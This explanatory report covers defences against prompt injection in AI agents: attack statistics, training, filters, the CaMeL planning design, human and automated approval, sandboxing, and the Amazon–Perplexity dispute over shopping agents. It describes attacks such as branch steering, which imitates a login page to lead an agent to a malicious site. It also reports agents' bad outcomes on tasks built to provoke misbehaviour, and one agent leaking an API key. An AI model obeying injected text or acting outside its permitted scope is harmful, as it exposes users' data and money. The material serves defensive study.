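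One test reverses the ranking of Anthropic's own models in the table of fixed attacks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. The attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40 scenarios, but against Sonnet 5 in only 7. Fable 5.1 has the best score in the table, but that score would be a poor reason to trust it against a persistent attacker. Anthropic calls Gray Swan's test deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks discovery with every attempt.

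### Training and filters

One defence is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to find attacks that succeed, then trains its models on them. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. The improvement was only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red's attacks, so Astra had already been trained on similar ones.

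Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Training can also make an agent less useful if it learns to distrust legitimate instructions, such as the notification rule in the Meridian email.

A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, can check incoming material before the agent acts on it. Anthropic uses such checks in many of its products. In Claude Code's default mode, another classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. If each classifier independently missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both. In practice, an attack that disguises its purpose well may get past both, so the combined miss rate could be higher than 1%.

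The automated attacker got through to Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios without the incoming checks and in 18 with them. Filters have improved. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser in late 2025, using an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. The original safeguards reduced the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Filters also require extra computing and cause false alarms, for example when an agent helping a security team has to read emails that quote real attacks.

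Models can also ask the user before they act. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that the test, which was designed for agents that act at once, did not work on it. Asking first stops some attacks but takes up the user's time.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Instead of teaching the model to resist bad instructions, a developer can design the system so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses the actions. Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. For the kettle request, the first model would see only the user's words and write a program like this:

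```python
reviews = read_reviews(["kettle A", "kettle B", "kettle C"])
best = ask_reader(reviews, "Which kettle has the best reviews?")
show_user(best)
```

A second model, here called through `ask_reader`, reads the reviews but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program's three lines. None of them involves the shopping basket, and the injected sentence can't add a line that does.

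An injection can still change the value of `best`. Choosing the wrong kettle does little harm, but if the program took an email address from a web page and sent an invoice to it, an injection could substitute the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's rules, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as ordinary Python functions. A rule could forbid sending an invoice to any address that came from a web page.

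CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill and colleagues (2026) call the resulting reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest". They extended the design to several agents, because an injection that one agent finds in a database can reach the next in an ordinary message. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attacks succeeded in the main test of the extended design. In another test, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with separate safeguards.

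This approach is much harder to use on a screen. With an API, a developer knows in advance that `get_order` returns a status and a locker number, so the first model can write the whole program without seeing either. On a screen, the next click depends on where the button is, whether a pop-up covers it and what the last click did. The agent has to keep looking at the screen, and anything it sees there may contain an attacker's text.

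*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write the full plan beforehand, with a branch for each situation it expects. With this method, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance on OSWorld, so an agent that normally completes 80% of tasks would complete no more than about 46%. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because of the stronger planner.

Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. A plan may include steps for a login page, and a hostile page can imitate one to make the agent follow the steps its own planner wrote. The paper calls this branch steering and shows that it can send an agent to a malicious website, so a fixed plan for screens needs further protection.

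### Solved, or only reduced

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder contrasts this with Anthropic's later results for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic describes as nearly immune in its own software. With the product's safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule for zero results given earlier, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. When Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios to its benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

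Unlike both companies, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that training and prompts offer no formal guarantee, even when they score well, but that a design like CaMeL can block forbidden flows of data regardless of the injected text. *Learning to Inject* objects that agents following fixed plans lose the flexibility that makes them useful.

The evidence supports OpenAI's caution for agents that decide what to do as they read. Their scores have improved quickly, but attackers who adapt still get through. For tasks that someone can plan in advance, CaMeL nearly solves the problem of hijacked actions, though an injection can still corrupt an answer. Many jobs can't be planned in advance, such as sorting out an inbox, where the agent has to read the mail before it knows what to do.

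## Isolation, permissions and approval

Training and filters don't stop every hidden instruction, so developers also limit what an agent's actions can do, whatever prompted them. First, the harness offers only certain operations and may refuse some uses of them. A person or a second model may then have to approve an action. Finally, the sandbox and the network determine what it can reach.

### The badge form, layer by layer

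OpenAI's practice page for visitor badges implements most of these layers in a few dozen lines of code. The user wants a badge for Mira. The driver only lets the model read the page, type and click, so the model can't scroll or open another tab.

Before the driver types or clicks, the harness runs a confirmation check. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def confirm(action, target, text=None):
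    if action == "type":
        return target == "name" and text == "Mira"
    return action == "click" and target == "save"
```

The full version also checks that the browser is still on the right page and tab. This check is ordinary code, so nothing written on the page can override it. The browser runs in a sandbox, without the environment variables in which programmers often keep keys. The harness blocks every network request from the page and ends the run after at most six steps.

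| Attempted action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Open a second tab | The driver offers no such operation |
| Type "Anna" as the name | The confirmation check refuses |
| Type "Mira" as the name | Goes ahead |
| Click "Create badge" | Goes ahead |
| Load a page from the internet | The network rule blocks the request |

The check is applied to each action separately, so it also allows a click on "Create badge" while the name box is still empty. The script would catch this at the end, when it compares the page's message with "Badge ready: Mira" and reports an error if they differ. By then, a real badge printer would already have printed a blank badge.

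Like the parcel driver, this one can be strict because its task has a known result. OpenAI offers an even stricter arrangement, called Decisions, for applications where every allowed action is known in advance. The application lists complete actions, such as sending a customer's request to billing or technical support, and the model only picks one.

### What a harness can check in advance

How well a harness can judge requests that no programmer foresaw depends on the interface.

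| Request from the model | What the harness knows before carrying it out |
|---|---|
| `refund(order=1042, amount=30)` | The operation, the order and the amount |
| Click the control with reference `save` | The control's name and role |
| Click at (648, 108) | A position on the screen |
| Run a script | The text of the script |

A developer can limit the refund call to €50 with one line of code, provided the API behaves as documented. Applying the same rule to a click is harder, because the harness has to identify (648, 108) as the "Confirm refund" button and read the amount from another part of the page. In a browser, it can often get both from the page's structure, but in a program that draws its own controls, it may have only the pixels.

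A script can hide its effects even from someone who reads every line:

```python
for name in open("old_files.txt").read().splitlines():
    os.remove(name)
```

A script that deletes every file in a list could remove three temporary files or a year of invoices, depending on what the list contains. Banning particular commands doesn't help much, because a program can delete a file in many ways. Having the operating system check each operation as it happens and refuse any change outside a chosen folder is more reliable.

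That works for files and network connections but not for clicks inside a script. When a Python program moves the mouse, the operating system can't easily distinguish a click that opens an email from one that deletes it. The code tool that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra allows such programs, so developers who use it depend more on isolation and on limiting what the agent's account can do.

### Asking a person

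OpenAI tells developers to have users confirm purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission. This is sensible, because a web page can send text to its server before anyone presses "Submit".

Coding agents have asked for approval much more often. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Frequent prompts also lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some developers turn off all the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting.

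Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But in a test with dangerous commands, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the developer blog Hyrax reports. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

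Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem. Even at the start of a session, the testers let through more than four out of five dangerous commands, perhaps because a shell command can be hard to understand at a glance.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. Users may review requests more carefully if an agent asks for approval less often and on larger decisions.

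### Asking a second model

Until April 2026, Codex users had to choose between frequent approval requests and a "Full Access" mode with little oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a third option: a separate agent decides whether to approve actions on the user's behalf.

The main agent stays in its sandbox, which either limits it to reading files or also lets it edit those in its working folder. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must request approval to go beyond these limits, and the reviewer answers instead of the user. Requests that reach the reviewer include edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network connections and visits to new websites (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*). The reviewer receives a shortened transcript with each request. If the reviewer refuses,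 the agent gets the reason and can try something safer, but too many refusals end the turn.

Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often in this mode than with manual approval, by the company's count. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, even more than Claude Code's users do. A high approval rate is harmless if the reviewer still catches the dangerous requests. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) and missed 116, and it did no worse late in a session.

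In August 2026, Anthropic made this kind of review the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says that team and enterprise users with automatic review submit about 25% more code changes, though the people who adopted it may already have been more productive.

On the computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, the share of bad outcomes was lower with automatic review:

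| Model | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Because of that selection, the percentages don't indicate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Codex users also never encounter the research version without any confirmation.

Review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes, so it can make up for much of a weaker model's poor judgment. But Astra did better without a reviewer than Sol did with one. It is less clear whether review helped Astra at all. In a test of 1,000 tasks, Astra's bad outcomes would fall from 24 to 18 with review, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the remaining bad outcomes may involve actions that stay inside the sandbox and never reach the reviewer.

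### What the sandbox and network allow

The last layer can limit the damage even if the model, the user and the reviewer all make the same mistake. An agent in a separate virtual machine with a fresh browser profile has none of the user's cookies, so it can't open the user's mail. OpenAI recommends this isolation and a list of permitted websites and actions. It also advises developers to keep passwords out of page text and screenshots.

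A list of permitted websites restricts where an agent can send data, but not what it sends. The agent that published an API key on GitLab was using a site its task required. A permitted service may also have connections of its own, as OpenAI's package manager did.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Some jobs can't be isolated at all. For example, an agent that files expense claims needs the real inbox and bank records. In these cases, the developer can restrict the agent's accounts instead, such as by giving it a bank login that can view transactions but not make transfers.

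### The user's permission and the service's

These safeguards enforce the wishes of the user or the user's employer. A website's owner may still object to an agent that the user has authorised. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. The browser runs on the user's own computer (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

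In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that the assistant concealed what it was, which made it harder for Amazon to manage security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details, and that Comet gave customers worse service, such as by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's legal complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

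Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Stays kept the order from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), and on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw it out. Amazon's main claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The judges found that the user, not Perplexity's assistant, was the person accessing Amazon, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried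 that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before them, and added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

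Comet's design also mattered. According to the description the judges accepted, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. If an agent uses a browser hosted by its developer, the developer's servers do contact the shop's, so a court might well decide differently.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and showing users a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that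 Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

Amazon compares these agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weak for Comet, which works in the customer's own account, much as a human assistant might. Amazon's complaint about concealment is stronger, because a shop that can't recognise agents will find it harder to tell a customer's agent from a thief's program using a stolen login. But recognising agents would also let the shop shut out competitors.

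### Identification and WebMCP

Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text, which any program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The website can then verify which company runs the agent, though the signature doesn't prove that the user approved a particular purchase. A company has little reason to identify its agent to a website that blocks every agent it recognises.

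WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. The page would describe each tool with a name and a schema, like an MCP server. A shop could offer `add_to_basket(product, quantity)`, so the agent wouldn't have to find a button, and the harness could check the product and quantity before the call. Amazon could use such a tool to offer the option to add a product to an existing delivery.

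A website would presumably offer tools only for what it wants agents to do. A shop might offer a tool for filling a basket but none for comparing prices without advertisements, and users would still want their agents to compare prices through the ordinary page. WebMCP doesn't settle whether agents may do this. As with MCP, the harness can't simply trust the tool descriptions, because a dishonest site could offer an `add_to_basket` tool that places an order.
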